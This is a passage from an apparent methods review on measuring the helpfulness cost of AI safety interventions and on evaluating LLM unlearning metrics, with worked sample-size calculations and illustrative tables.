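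Even a good proxy will correlate weakly with rated helpfulness within one setting if the answers are all about equally helpful or the judge's ratings are noisy. Rating some answers twice would show how much of the weakness comes from noisy ratings. But until the correlation is clearly positive, the study has no evidence that the proxy can be used to choose between working settings.

### Comparing methods at the same level of safety

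Researchers can adjust the strength of most safety interventions, and a weaker setting usually does less damage to helpfulness. A method can therefore look more useful just because its default setting is weaker. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows success on benign tasks at three levels of safety.

| Method | 20% of attacks succeed | 10% succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 76% | 70% |
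| B | 80% | 78% | 74% |

Suppose A's default setting lets 20% of attacks succeed and B's lets 5% succeed. Comparing the defaults would make A look more useful, by 79% to 74%, although B is more useful at every matched attack success rate.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares a steering method with a simpler system that detects suspicious requests and sends a stock refusal. At the same attack success, the two refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, 46.3% and 47.5%, so steering had no real advantage. At higher steering strengths, the text became incoherent, and measured attack success rose while measured over-refusal fell, although the model was not complying with the attacks. The study identified refusals by their wording, which incoherent text probably doesn't contain. Comparing the systems at equal attack success is therefore meaningful only at settings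 where the model still writes coherently.

Researchers can also match methods on usefulness and compare their safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the weights of the original model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta$$

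They choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the original model's performance on material the model should retain. They measure performance by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest, the score is 0.75.

Before matching, gradient ascent scored near zero on both forgotten and retained material, which could be mistaken for thorough forgetting. In one test, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. After mixing had restored most of the retained knowledge, gradient ascent had lowered extraction strength on the forgotten authors only from 0.77 to 0.70, while a variant with a term to protect other answers had lowered it to 0.10. Their retention scores matched only approximately, at 0.78 and 0.72, but that gap is small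 compared with the difference in forgetting.

A single matched point can still be unrepresentative, so a study should publish the whole curve. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) plots the best utility each method reaches at a given level of forgetting or beyond. It summarises the curve by the area under it, which is 1 if the method reaches the forgetting target without losing utility and 0 if it forgets nothing. Two curves of different shapes can have the same area, so the number can't replace the plot. One of the paper's figures rescales the areas so that the best method on each benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This makes small differences easy to see but exaggerates them. With only two methods, areas of 0.90 and 0.91 would become 0 and 1.

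Averages over prompts can also hide large differences between them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) scored how far one model had erased knowledge internally, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). The average over 361 questions was 0.076. The 21 yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, and every other type averaged below 0.05, so 6% of the questions accounted for nearly half of the total. A loss of helpfulness can be just as concentrated, for example in medical questions, and only results for each prompt would reveal it.

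### How many prompts does a study need?

Results for each prompt also make a study more sensitive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The number of questions needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the study is designed to detect, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the comparison. The two *z* values set the error rates. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power), and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

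Suppose a safety intervention lowers success on benign tasks from 80% to 77%, so $\delta$ is 0.03. If each model answers a separate sample of prompts, the variances of the two success rates add up:

$$\sigma^2 = 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23 = 0.3371$$

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3371}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900 \text{ prompts for each model}$$

Now suppose both models answer the same prompts, and the intervention makes 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right. The drop is still three points, but the other 91% of prompts show no difference:

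$$\sigma^2 = 0.06 + 0.03 - 0.03^2 = 0.0891$$

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0891}{0.03^2} \approx 780 \text{ prompts}$$

The reduction in sample size depends on how often the two models differ. If 15% of answers got worse and 12% got better, the drop would again be three points, but the study would need about 2,350 prompts. A small pilot can estimate these percentages.

With only 200 prompts and the original percentages, the study would detect the drop about 30% of the time, so a nonsignificant difference would be weak evidence that the model was still as useful. To claim that it was, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate and show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. For example, an interval from a four-point loss to a two-point gain doesn't exclude a three-point loss.

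Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that averaging over repeated answers lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

Rewording the same question helps much less than adding new ones, because a model that fails one version often fails the others. The same applies to several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the overlap made the standard error three times as large. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study would need nine times as many questions to make up for it.

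### How unlearning researchers have tested their metrics

Unlearning researchers have already tested many of their metrics this way, though mainly metrics of forgetting. In the 2024 study that introduced weight mixing, Wang and colleagues compared scores before and after attempts to recover the removed knowledge. A reliable metric should rank the models similarly both times. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, while ROUGE was among the least reliable and perplexity sometimes reversed the ranking.

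Later, in *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on the facts in question and 30 on similar material without them, so that they could be certain which models had that knowledge. They define a metric's faithfulness as how well it separates the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They define its robustness as how stable its score stays when researchers compress the model's weights or briefly retrain the model on the forgotten material. A metric needs both, because one that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but useless. The robustness test excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody would use them.

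Lee and colleagues found a flaw in the robustness formula. It penalised a metric when its score rose after compression, which suggests that hidden knowledge has resurfaced, but not when the score fell because the model now wrote worse. They replaced it with a formula that penalises both:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

where *m* and *m′* are the scores before and after compression. If ROUGE fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the old formula would give a perfect 1 and the new one gives 0.67. The table compares the two studies. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

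| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio (right against wrong answers) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The studies used different sets of unlearned models, so the new formula may not explain all of the change. Extraction strength did well in both studies. The new metric that Lee and colleagues proposed, which uses the model's internal activations, had the highest overall score in 2026, at 0.95.

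These rankings don't carry over to every kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tested 13 metrics on a model that also takes images, and BLEU and ROUGE-L, two measures of word overlap, ranked first and second. But word overlap can miss knowledge that a model paraphrases. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that scored near zero on standard forgetting metrics, including ROUGE-L, but still revealed the sensitive information in different words.

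Measures of usefulness have been tested less in this way. Dorna and colleagues rank unlearning methods partly by a utility score, and one of its two components is the fluency of replies about the forgotten material. They test twelve metrics of forgetting for faithfulness and robustness, but not that fluency score. The same design could test it on one group of models known to be useful and another known to be damaged, including models that write fluently but refuse every request.
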